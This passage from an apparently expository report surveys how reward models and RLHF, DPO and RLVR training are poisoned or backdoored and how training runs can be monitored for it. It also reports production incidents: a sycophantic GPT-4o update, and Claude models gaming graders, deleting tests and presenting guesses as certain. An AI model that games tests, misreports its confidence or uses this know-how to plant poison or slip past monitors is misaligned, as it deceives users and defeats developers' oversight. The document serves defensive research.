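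| Target and tone | Dataset | Before selection | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer, favourable | HH-RLHF | 11.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Refugees, favourable | HH-RLHF | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Antifa, unfavourable | HH-RLHF | 1.9 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 55.7 |
| Pfizer, unfavourable | SHP | 9.7 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Coca-Cola, favourable | SHP | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
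| Pfizer, unfavourable | HH-RLHF | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Favourable attacks worked much better. Ten of the 12 ended with the target mentioned in more than 93% of responses, often in answers to unrelated questions, so anyone who read a few responses would have noticed. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid notice by aiming for mentions only on certain prompts, but they didn't test this.

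They also looked for conditions that separate successful attacks from failed ones. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the poisoned reward model preferred the rewrites to the original preferred responses at least 82.8% of the time. The favourable Coca-Cola attack on SHP failed despite a preference of 94%, so a strong preference was not enough. Every attack succeeded when the starting policy already mentioned the target in the desired tone more than 5.3% of the time. The researchers infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model probably needs a target that the policy already mentions about that often.

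In their own figures, six of the 12 attacks that started at or below 5.3% still succeeded, including the favourable one on refugees, which began at 3.1%. The 5.3% therefore looks less like a minimum, and a developer can't rule out a target just because the starting policy rarely mentions it.

In an appendix, the researchers plot the reward model's scores after each round. The scores rise throughout training, which they take as a sign that other reinforcement learning algorithms, such as PPO, would be vulnerable too. The rise is weak evidence of poisoning, because scores also rise when a developer tunes against a clean reward model.

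### What a clean reward model picks

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran one test that comes close to monitoring with a reference reward model. They used a clean reward model to pick the best of the poisoned policy's responses to each prompt at each stage, without training the policy on these picks. Before selection began and after the first round, the clean model picked few responses that mentioned the target, although the policy had written some and the poisoned reward model preferred them. Once most of the responses mentioned the target, the clean model picked them too.

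Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the clean model doesn't care about the target at all, the poisoned model always picks a response that mentions it, and both choose from the same 32 responses. If a share q of responses mention the target, the clean model picks a response without it, while the poisoned model picks one with it, on a share of prompts equal to

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^{32}$$

The two models' choices differ on 46% of prompts when q is 2%, 87% when q is 10%, 50% when q is 50%, and 1% when q is 99%. They differ most while the target is still fairly rare, and by the end they agree almost everywhere because the policy rarely writes anything but the target. In the Pfizer attack on HH-RLHF, the policy's rate of producing the target rose from 12% to 73% in a single round, so an alarm based on the reference model's choices would have had to fire before or during that round.

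Comparing scores with those of a fixed response from the starting policy would keep the gap visible for longer, but by that later stage the policy has already learned the behaviour, so the developer would have to go back to an earlier version.

The strength of the signal also depends on the reference model's training data. On HH-RLHF, the clean model chose rewrites 22% of the time and the poisoned one 88%, a gap of 66 percentage points. On SHP the gap was only 25 points, because the clean model already preferred the rewrites to the originals 65% of the time. PaLM 2 may write better than many Reddit users, so a clean model would prefer some of the rewrites for their quality alone, as with those in *PoisonBench*.

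The clean model in this test was trained on the same dataset without the poison, which a real developer wouldn't have. A reference model trained on other data would also differ from the main one on many legitimate matters of taste. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least different sources for the reward model and the supervised fine-tuning, so that one poisoned dataset can't corrupt both.

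### A monitor in five steps

A developer could combine these signals in one procedure. Nobody has tested the whole of it against poison, although each part uses measurements that a tuning run already makes possible. At the start, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts, say 10,000, and it answers them again at regular intervals. Keeping the prompts the same prevents a change in the mix of questions from looking like a change in the policy. The developer puts both reward models on a scale where the starting policy's responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and then does the following at each check:

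1. Plot the reward curve, for all responses together and for each subject separately.
2. Score the same responses with the reference reward model and plot the gap between the two averages, again by subject.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the starting policy by subject, to find where the policy has changed most.
4. Count words, names and phrases, and list those that have become much more common than in the starting policy's responses.
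5. For each word on the list, compare the average reward of responses that contain it with that of responses that don't, under both reward models.

The last step gives a single number for each feature f:

$$D_f = \big[\bar r_{\text{with } f} - \bar r_{\text{without } f}\big]_{\text{main}} - \big[\bar r_{\text{with } f} - \bar r_{\text{without } f}\big]_{\text{reference}}$$

A large positive D means that the main reward model gives higher scores to responses with the feature and the reference model doesn't. The comparison should be between responses to the same prompt, or at least on the same subject. Otherwise, a word that mostly appears in answers to easy questions would seem to raise the score.

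A developer can also edit the word out of a response and score it again. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead replaced each target with a comparable name, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or Merck for Pfizer. The poisoned models' preference for the rewrites fell from 88% to 64% on HH-RLHF and from 90% to 75% on SHP. The reward models had evidently learned to reward the target itself, but some of the preference carried over to similar names. Swapping a brand for its rival would therefore underestimate the bonus, so deleting the brand may be the better test.

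### One subject jumps while the average barely moves

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 prompts are about soft drinks and that the attacker has poisoned the reward model in favour of one brand. The starting policy names the brand in two of its 100 answers. Two later checks might look like this:

| | Step 800 | Step 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward, all responses | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average reward, other subjects | 0.50 | 0.51 |
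| Average reward, soft drinks | 0.61 | 2.59 |
| Reference model's average, all responses | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Reference model's average, soft drinks | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Soft-drink answers that name the brand | 4 | 70 |
| Main reward with the brand / without it | 3.3 / 0.5 | 3.4 / 0.7 |
| Reference reward with the brand / without it | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |

The overall average reward rises by 0.03, about 0.02 of it because of the poison. With a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 responses has a sampling error of 0.01, so this rise would not look unusual. Neither would the growth in the overall gap between the reward and the reference model's score, from 0.03 to 0.05. Among answers about soft drinks, however, the average reward rises by two points while the reference model's average score hardly changes.

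The total divergence from the starting policy is just as uninformative. Raising the brand's frequency from 2% to 70% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.1 on soft-drink prompts, but adds only 0.02 to the average over all prompts. A KL penalty also does little to stop the poison. With β at 0.001, as in Bai and colleagues' training, the penalty is about 0.002 points per soft-drink answer, compared with a bonus of 2.7.

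Counting words would reveal the brand even without grouping the prompts by subject, because its mentions rise from two in 10,000 responses to 70, an increase about eight times its sampling error. But a developer who checks 50,000 words will find many others that have changed, some by chance and many because tuning changes how a policy writes. The developer can use D to narrow the list. For the brand, D is 2.9 at step 900.

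The measured bonus is also 2.9 at step 800, before the brand has spread, but that estimate is based on four responses, too few to trust when the developer is testing thousands of words. A developer who suspects particular names could insert them into ordinary responses and measure the bonus before tuning starts. Otherwise, changes in the policy are the best guide to what to test.

### Smooth curves and honest jumps

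A poisoned run can still produce a smooth training curve. In the example, a subject that makes up 1% of the prompts has too little effect on the average to stand out, and a secret trigger that the tuning prompts lack would not change the curve at all. The effect of poisoning can also grow gradually. Unfavourable mentions of Antifa roughly tripled or quadrupled in each of the first two rounds and doubled in the third, so the policy never jumped from almost none to nearly all.

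A baseline taken after supervised fine-tuning can also mislead if the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues had poisoned theirs, so their SHP policy mentioned Shell favourably in 31% of responses before the first round of selection. A monitor that uses that policy as its baseline treats 31% as normal. For word counts, the model before any fine-tuning is a safer baseline, though fine-tuning also changes the counts of many other words.

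Jumps can also have innocent causes. For example, the policy may learn to give a crisis line's number to people who write about suicide. The number then appears suddenly in conversations on that subject and earns a large bonus from the reward model, as the developer intended. If the reference model was trained on few such conversations, it won't reward the number, and D will be high. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments also spread without an attacker, although they were undesirable.

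Once the monitor flags a name, the developer can search the training data for it and see which annotators or files the relevant comparisons came from, which can help settle what happened. In the earlier soft-drink example, 500 of the 520 comparisons about the drink came from the attacker. Looking up one word is easy, but searching the whole dataset for anomalies would be hard because the rewrites closely resemble honest responses in wording and meaning. If many annotators compared responses that mention the crisis line and they agree about it, the jump probably comes from honest feedback, unless one attacker controls their accounts.

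### Outliers inside a reward model

Researchers have measured several other methods that could feed into such a monitor. The first comes from work on reward hacking and uses the reward model's internal representation of a response instead of its words. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM, which has to compress each response into a list of numbers before scoring it. The training rewards the list for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping any other information about the text. Their detector then works in four steps:

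1. Compute the list of numbers, s, for many responses from the starting policy and for responses from the current one.
2. Measure how far each current response lies from the starting policy's responses, using the squared Mahalanobis distance below. Here μ is the average of the starting responses and Σ records how much they vary in each direction.
3. Convert the distance into the probability that an ordinary starting response would lie at least that far out, assuming the starting responses follow a bell-shaped distribution.
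4. Report the share of current responses for which that probability is below 1%. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

The distance measures how far a response is from the average relative to the normal spread in each direction. A response 2 units from the average is four standard deviations out along a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only one standard deviation out where it is 2. In a test on one model, Euclidean and cosine distance, which ignore the spread, did not clearly separate the bad responses from the rest.

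Miao and colleagues tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 label responses that showed reward hacking, such as excessive caution, answers that missed the question, and repetitive padding. These responses lay far from the starting policy's responses, while normal ones stayed close. When a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP started low and then rose sharply, and GPT-4's ratings of the policy's answers declined late in training. The researchers suggest using MOP to decide when to stop a run.

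They didn't test MOP on planted poison, and it may not work as well there. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict preferences, but poisoned labels make the target content predictive, so InfoRM should keep it. That could help detection, since responses about the soft drink might then form a distant group. But if the starting policy already mentions the target often, such responses fall within the normal range. In the example above, even if all 70 answers with the brand were outliers, MOP would rise only from about 1% to 1.7%, so a developer would again have to compute it separately for each subject.

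The method also depends on InfoRM. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking.

### Directions in the weights

The one measured method that researchers tried on models poisoned through RLHF examines how training changed the model's weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the tuned model's. They then extract the 20 directions of largest change from two matrices in each layer, because they expect the strongest changes to correspond to newly learned behaviour. Their method, WeightWatch, records the lowest and highest activity along each direction while the tuned model processes ordinary text. It flags any later input whose activity falls outside that range, then widens the range to include it.

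An ordinary input causes a false alarm if it sets a new maximum or minimum along any direction. The n-th ordinary input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take roughly 256,000 ordinary inputs.

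Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on five models that other researchers had poisoned through RLHF, following Rando and Tramèr's attack, which uses a secret word as the trigger. WeightWatch flagged 99.74% of prompts containing the trigger, with a false positive rate of 0.70% on ordinary traffic and 0.26% on exam questions. BEAT, a detector that doesn't use the model's internals, caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts on the same models, at a false positive rate of 2%.

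These are the strongest detection figures for any poison delivered through RLHF in the experiments covered so far, but they measure whether WeightWatch catches the trigger when someone uses it on the finished model, not whether a developer could detect the poison during tuning. Another test used WeightWatch to search a large sample of traffic for strange behaviour without specifying that behaviour in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan warn that this can't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the sample.

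Common triggers are also hard to detect. On a model backdoored by ordinary fine-tuning, WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. The researchers attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were frequent in the traffic used to set the normal limits. PoisonBench's trigger "What do you think?" could cause the same problem. Because every flag widens the limits, WeightWatch may also miss the second use of a trigger after flagging the first.

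A developer could run the same comparison on successive versions of the policy during tuning and look at which transcripts are most extreme along each new direction. This may reveal even narrow content. Zhong and Raghunathan found three directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, in a model whose fine-tuning data was only about 0.1% such material. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the same data and produced no directions, so whether a direction appears seems to depend more on how much the data changed the model's behaviour than on how much data there was. Nobody has reported this experiment on a tuning run with a poisoned reward model, and a brand that the model praises without any trigger may be harder to isolate than a secret word.

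### Features in place of words

Word counts miss poison that has no fixed vocabulary, such as a slanted opinion or a flattering style. Researchers could instead count concepts, using the sparse autoencoders that Shi and colleagues trained on reward models. The highest-ranked feature in those autoencoders, for example, responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

Their label-flipping attack shows how much such features matter to a reward model. In a 1-billion-parameter model, flipping the 0.5% of labels ranked highest by the safety features cut accuracy on safety comparisons from 92% to 83%. Flipping the top 5% cut it to 72%, whereas accuracy was 93% after flipping a random 5%. Shi and colleagues used the features to create the poisoned labels but didn't test whether the features could also help detect them.

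Adapting the method to a tuning run would mean comparing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's, where Shi and colleagues compared preferred responses with rejected ones. If h⁺ is a feature's total activity on the current responses and h⁻ its total on the starting ones, their score becomes

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps very rare features from getting extreme scores by chance. Unfortunately, narrow poison would be exactly such a feature. With C = 200, a common feature that rises from 100 to 300 scores 0.33, while one that rises from 0 to 20 scores 0.09. Someone looking for poison would need a much smaller constant and would have to accept more false alarms.

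The autoencoder must also have learned a feature for the target. Shi and colleagues trained theirs first on general text and then on safety comparisons. When they skipped the second stage, flipping the 0.5% of labels with the highest scores lowered safety accuracy only to 91%. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that an autoencoder can't learn a feature for a backdoor unless enough of its training data activates the backdoor. They cite a benchmark on which autoencoders' detection score fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when examples of the concept dropped from half of the data to 1%.

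### When a program gives the reward

Every method that compares scores assumes that a reward model learned something wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check answers to mathematical or coding problems, so there is no reward model to corrupt or to compare with a reference. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can still plant a backdoor by adding poisoned prompts to the training set, even though the checking program works correctly. On these prompts, the policy can earn the reward for the checkable problem only if it complies with a harmful request.

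About 200 poisoned prompts, in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, were enough to plant the backdoor. On the mathematics task, the trigger made the five tested models produce harmful answers 64% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on the clean problems alone. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones and solved mathematics problems about as well. When Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts constant, the attack's success rate hardly changed.

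Overall reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are) didn't deviate noticeably from those of clean training, while harmful behaviour rose steadily. The 200 poisoned prompts were 2.4% of the 8,200 in the data, so if the share of them earning a reward rose from 50% to 90%, the overall success rate would rise by only one percentage point. Rewards on the poisoned prompts, however, varied less and less as the policy came to comply consistently. A developer who tracked rewards separately for each source of prompts might have noticed this, provided the attacker's prompts all came from one source.

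Defences applied after training lowered the attack success rate on one small model only slightly, from 69% to between 57% and 62%. Two of them worked much better against a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, cutting its success rate from 79% to less than 30%. Guo and colleagues also found that RLHF was the hardest of the three training methods to backdoor with the same number of poisoned items, because the attacker has to corrupt a reward model first and the resulting signal is weak. These results all come from one team and from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

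A monitor for this kind of training has to rely on the content of the responses. This is easier than detecting a secret trigger in a reward model's data, because the poisoned prompts are part of the tuning set and the policy answers them during the run. Guo and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt and went through the data five times, so about 8,000 of some 328,000 responses in the mathematics run answered poisoned prompts. A safety classifier that read the responses should find a growing number of harmful ones, which nobody expects in a mathematics run. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their trigger needs lengthy instructions, which makes it easier to detect than a single secret word.

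## What production training runs have shown

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of reward signals that went wrong, or that a model tried to game, while they were training models for public release. In these cases, the developer's own reward accidentally favoured something the developer didn't want. The accounts show whether and how quickly people notice a narrow habit that a faulty reward has taught, but not whether they would notice a hidden attacker, who could choose a habit that attracts less attention.

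### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to the reward. OpenAI tunes its models on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users.

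OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A shift in the weights of reward signals can make training favor agreeable answers over frank ones, even if no signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeable but poor answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and the user-feedback signal scores it one point above. If the reward is a weighted average, the frank answer wins as long as user feedback has less than a third of the weight. At 30%, the agreeable answer loses by 0.05 points, and at 40% it wins by 0.1. The combined reward would rise in both cases as the policy learned. A developer who plotted the two signals separately would see the primary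 one fall at 40%, the kind of gap a reference reward model is supposed to expose. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone looked at the signals separately during the run.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed tests that need no live users) generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. An A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and decided to launch the model.

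The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The reward had just started using the same kind of votes, so the test shared its bias towards agreeable answers.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was therefore in use for four to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

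That speed probably depended on how widespread the behaviour was, because the model flattered everyone and so any user could complain. If the fault had affected only answers about one company, far fewer people would have seen it, and most of them would have had no reason to think it was odd.

The added signal came from the same kind of feedback button that Hillel and colleagues used to plant false claims. OpenAI doesn't mention manipulated votes. It attributes the shift to ordinary users favouring agreeable answers, a tendency that a shard ensemble wouldn't have exposed.

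OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. The second change is more useful against poisoned reward signals, because a dedicated test covers only behaviour the developer has already thought of.

### A reward that liked goblins

A few months later, OpenAI's models developed a much narrower habit, closer to what a poisoned reward might teach. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI says the habit developed gradually, without the collapsing test score or spike in a training metric that reveals some other faults.

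People noticed the problem first. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

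A monitor running during training might have missed the rise in mentions of "goblin". OpenAI gives no absolute frequencies, but suppose the word had appeared in one response in 10,000. On a fixed set of 10,000 test prompts, a 175% increase would raise the expected number of mentions from one to about three, and an unchanged rate would still produce three or more mentions 8% of the time. ChatGPT's traffic is large enough to measure the change precisely, but only after release.

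Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, released by March 2026, and OpenAI sorted them by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension, accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Responses with the Nerdy instruction therefore used the word about 78 times as often as responses without it.

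A habit tied to a special condition is much easier to detect if the developer tests each such condition separately, unless the condition is a secret trigger. Suppose again that "goblin" appears once per 10,000 responses overall. A test set of 10,000 prompts that mirrors ordinary traffic would include 250 with the Nerdy instruction and probably produce no more than one or two mentions. If the developer instead ran all 10,000 prompts with the Nerdy instruction, about 27 mentions would appear.

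OpenAI then looked for the cause in its training data. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for other outputs on the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

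The audit closely resembles the last step of the monitoring procedure described earlier, which compares the bonuses two reward models give the same word. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the bonus or the number of datasets, though a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. If there were exactly 21 and the words had no effect on the reward, 16 or more datasets would show a bonus by chance about 1.3% of the time. The result is fairly strong evidence for a word chosen in advance, as this one was, but it would be weak evidence for a word found by testing thousands.

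Comparing different reward signals probably made the cause visible. If the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on comparisons, which OpenAI doesn't specify, an ensemble trained on shards of those comparisons might well have agreed about goblins. The preference showed up across most of the datasets, so it is unlikely to have come from a small part of the data. Signals built for other purposes would not be expected to share it.

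### Why removing the reward was not enough

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, the company tracked how often such words appeared during training, with and without the instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The rate without the instruction was still much lower, but the behavior had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it.

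OpenAI describes a loop that could spread such a habit further. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain a particular word, so the policy uses that word more often. Developers then collect some of the policy's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the word from them even if nobody rewards it again. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with related tics including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an unusual animal would have thrown away good data.

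OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to avoid the subject. This became public when OpenAI published Codex's instructions. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that they included two directions not to mention goblins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

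A developer who discovered poisoned comparisons would face the same difficulty, because deleting them and retraining the reward model would not remove the poisoned policy's responses from later training sets. The developer would need to find which training sets contain those responses, and the target content might be much harder to search for than "goblin".

The goblin references were also unusually easy to notice because the word is rare and comic and looked out of place in answers about software. Even so, finding the cause took several months from the first word count. An attacker would more likely choose a brand name that fits the conversation.

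### Reading what the model did in training

Anthropic has described a different kind of monitoring, in which language models read training transcripts to look for reward hacking and unexpected behaviour. For its *System Card* (May 2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. An earlier Claude model summarised each one and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

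Anthropic's main finding was that Opus 4.8 mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models, although the comparison is anecdotal. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it worked out the scoring formula and optimised for that. In one early episode, while adding a post to a business's social media schedule, it listed what the grader "probably checks", though nobody had mentioned a grader.

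A rate of 0.1% is of the same order as the smallest poisoning rates that have worked in experiments, so these reviews can detect rare behaviour. This behaviour was easy to recognise, however, because the model wrote down what it was doing. Anthropic found no clear cases of similar open reasoning in the final model and reports that the trend didn't lead to more unwanted behaviour overall. But an earlier Claude model that reviewed a draft of the assessment pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process, and Anthropic agreed that it should ideally have better measurements.

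Anthropic automatically screened 15% of its reinforcement learning transcripts for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, published in July. To review the final phase of training, the company used summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from thousands of environments. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked noteworthy claims. The clearest problem was that Opus 5 stated answers confidently when its private reasoning showed that it was guessing. In one puzzle, it chose an option because that looked like the typical answer, then told the user that the diagonals lined up only in that option. More rarely, it edited or deleted tests to pass them.

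Screening 15% of transcripts should be more than enough to detect poison that produces obviously harmful answers. A random 15% of the run that Guo and colleagues poisoned would include about 1,200 responses to poisoned prompts. Reading a few hundred transcripts in full covers much less. If a habit appears in 0.1% of episodes, 400 random transcripts have only a one-in-three chance of including at least one example.

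The summaries can reveal a habit only if they record it. Anthropic's tools summarise transcripts, then summarise those summaries to bring out recurring or notable behaviour. A summary would probably mention that a model deleted a test, but not that it recommended a particular soft drink to someone planning a party. The same recommendation in 2,000 separate conversations could therefore be missing from every summary, whereas a word count over the same 1.5 million episodes would include it. Anthropic's researchers don't report word counts or comparisons between different reward models' scores in describing these two reviews, so the reviews don't test either of the detection methods that might find such a pattern.

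Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also become unreliable if that reasoning affects the reward, because the policy can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while behaving as before. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* covers another accident at OpenAI, in which the language models that help set the reward could see the private reasoning of the models in training during some of the reinforcement learning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

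In August 2026, OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the system combines classifiers of a model's internal activity with automated investigators, and tracks reasoning, tool use and possible safety violations in real time. This is a sensible way to look for a model that breaks out of its restrictions, but it could miss a policy trained on a poisoned reward, which may break no rule and show nothing unusual in its reasoning because it is writing the kind of answer that scores well.

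Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses deliberate tampering more directly, claiming that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That claim is part of an assessment of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would notice a model that had learned to favour one brand.

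## Attackers who know how the detector works

OpenAI and Anthropic found faults that nobody had designed to escape detection. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the poison to pass it, is a harder test, which researchers have rarely applied to the signals described so far. Each signal depends on an assumption that such an attacker can try to break. Shard models disagree only if the poison left some of them unaffected. Label filters work when planted labels look wrong. A reference reward model helps if its trusted data contradict what the attacker wants, and a monitor of the tuning run can detect only behaviour that the tuning prompts bring out.

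### Poison that reaches every shard

Reward models trained on separate shards of the data stop disagreeing once all of them have learned the poison. A random split makes this likely if an attack needs a fixed share of the data to succeed, because each shard gets about the same share of poison as the full dataset. Two theoretical papers suggest that attacks do need a fixed share when the honest data contradict the poisoned data.

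Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset until the trained policy comes close to a chosen target. They derive lower and upper bounds on how many the attacker needs, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarises the result as a number that grows linearly with the original dataset. The second paper also proves a lower bound of its own for label flips:

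$$\text{flips} \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

Here g† is the gradient of the clean data's training loss at the attacker's target policy. It measures how strongly the honest comparisons would pull the policy away from that target. The paper covers DPO with log-linear policies, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. For these policies, flipping a given label shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, and by at most 2β. The attacker needs enough flips to cancel the whole pull, so if the pull is 600 and β is 1, the attack takes at least 300 flips.

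The pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling a dataset without changing its mix roughly doubles both the pull and the minimum number of flips. A random shard with a twentieth of the data and a twentieth of the flips has about the same ratio of flips to pull as the full dataset, so the shard models should either all learn the poison or all escape it. A secret trigger is probably an exception again, because no honest comparison pulls against it.

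Neither paper trains an ensemble to check this, and Ghitu and Wicker's voting test didn't measure disagreement.

### Poison that acts only with a trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, wanted a secret word that would make a safety-trained model obey any harmful request. They took the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 comparisons, added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the safer response higher, for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

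| Poisoning rate | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

With only 212 comparisons (0.5%) poisoned, the reward model already preferred the harmful response more often than the safe one when the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed at any poisoning rate, so a standard test set would not reveal the attack. Six other triggers also worked, including one a single token long.

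The policy was much harder to backdoor than the reward model. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the rate that worked on the reward model. It appeared at 3% if PPO ran for two passes or if all the poisoned comparisons concerned murder, but the murder-only backdoor spread little to other topics. Rando and Tramèr call such rates probably impractical. That may be too optimistic, since four of the 70 annotators in the safety dataset that Wu and colleagues describe could have poisoned nearly 6% of it.

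The attack also relies on the developer reusing the reward model's prompts in the tuning run. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, about one tuning prompt in 20 ends with the trigger, so a monitor could find triggered prompts there. On these prompts, the clean 7B reward model ranked the safer response higher 73% of the time and the poisoned one 28% of the time, so they must have disagreed on at least 45% of the pairs. A developer who grouped the prompts by wording and compared the two models' scores would see a large gap, though Rando and Tramèr didn't test this as a detector.

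Tuning on fresh prompts would hide the trigger from the monitor, but it would also remove the route by which the backdoor reached the policy. It is unknown whether the attack would still work. An everyday phrase would be harder to notice than "SUDO", but in *PoisonBench* the everyday trigger was far weaker than an unusual one for at least one model and brand.

DPO has no second training stage that could weaken the poison's effect. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same data and the same kind of trigger, but chose which comparisons to poison by their influence on training. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for five passes through the data. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered responses at 3.42 out of 5. When the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, the score was 2.26 at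 the same rate and reached 3.43 only when 4% of the data was poisoned.

Choosing which comparisons to poison made little difference in Rando and Tramèr's experiments with PPO, so a poisoning rate measured on one training method is a poor guide to another. Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the starting policy, the more DPO tends to stay near that policy compared with RLHF. These bounds don't settle how the methods differ, because they assume simplified models and attackers who add comparisons of their own design.

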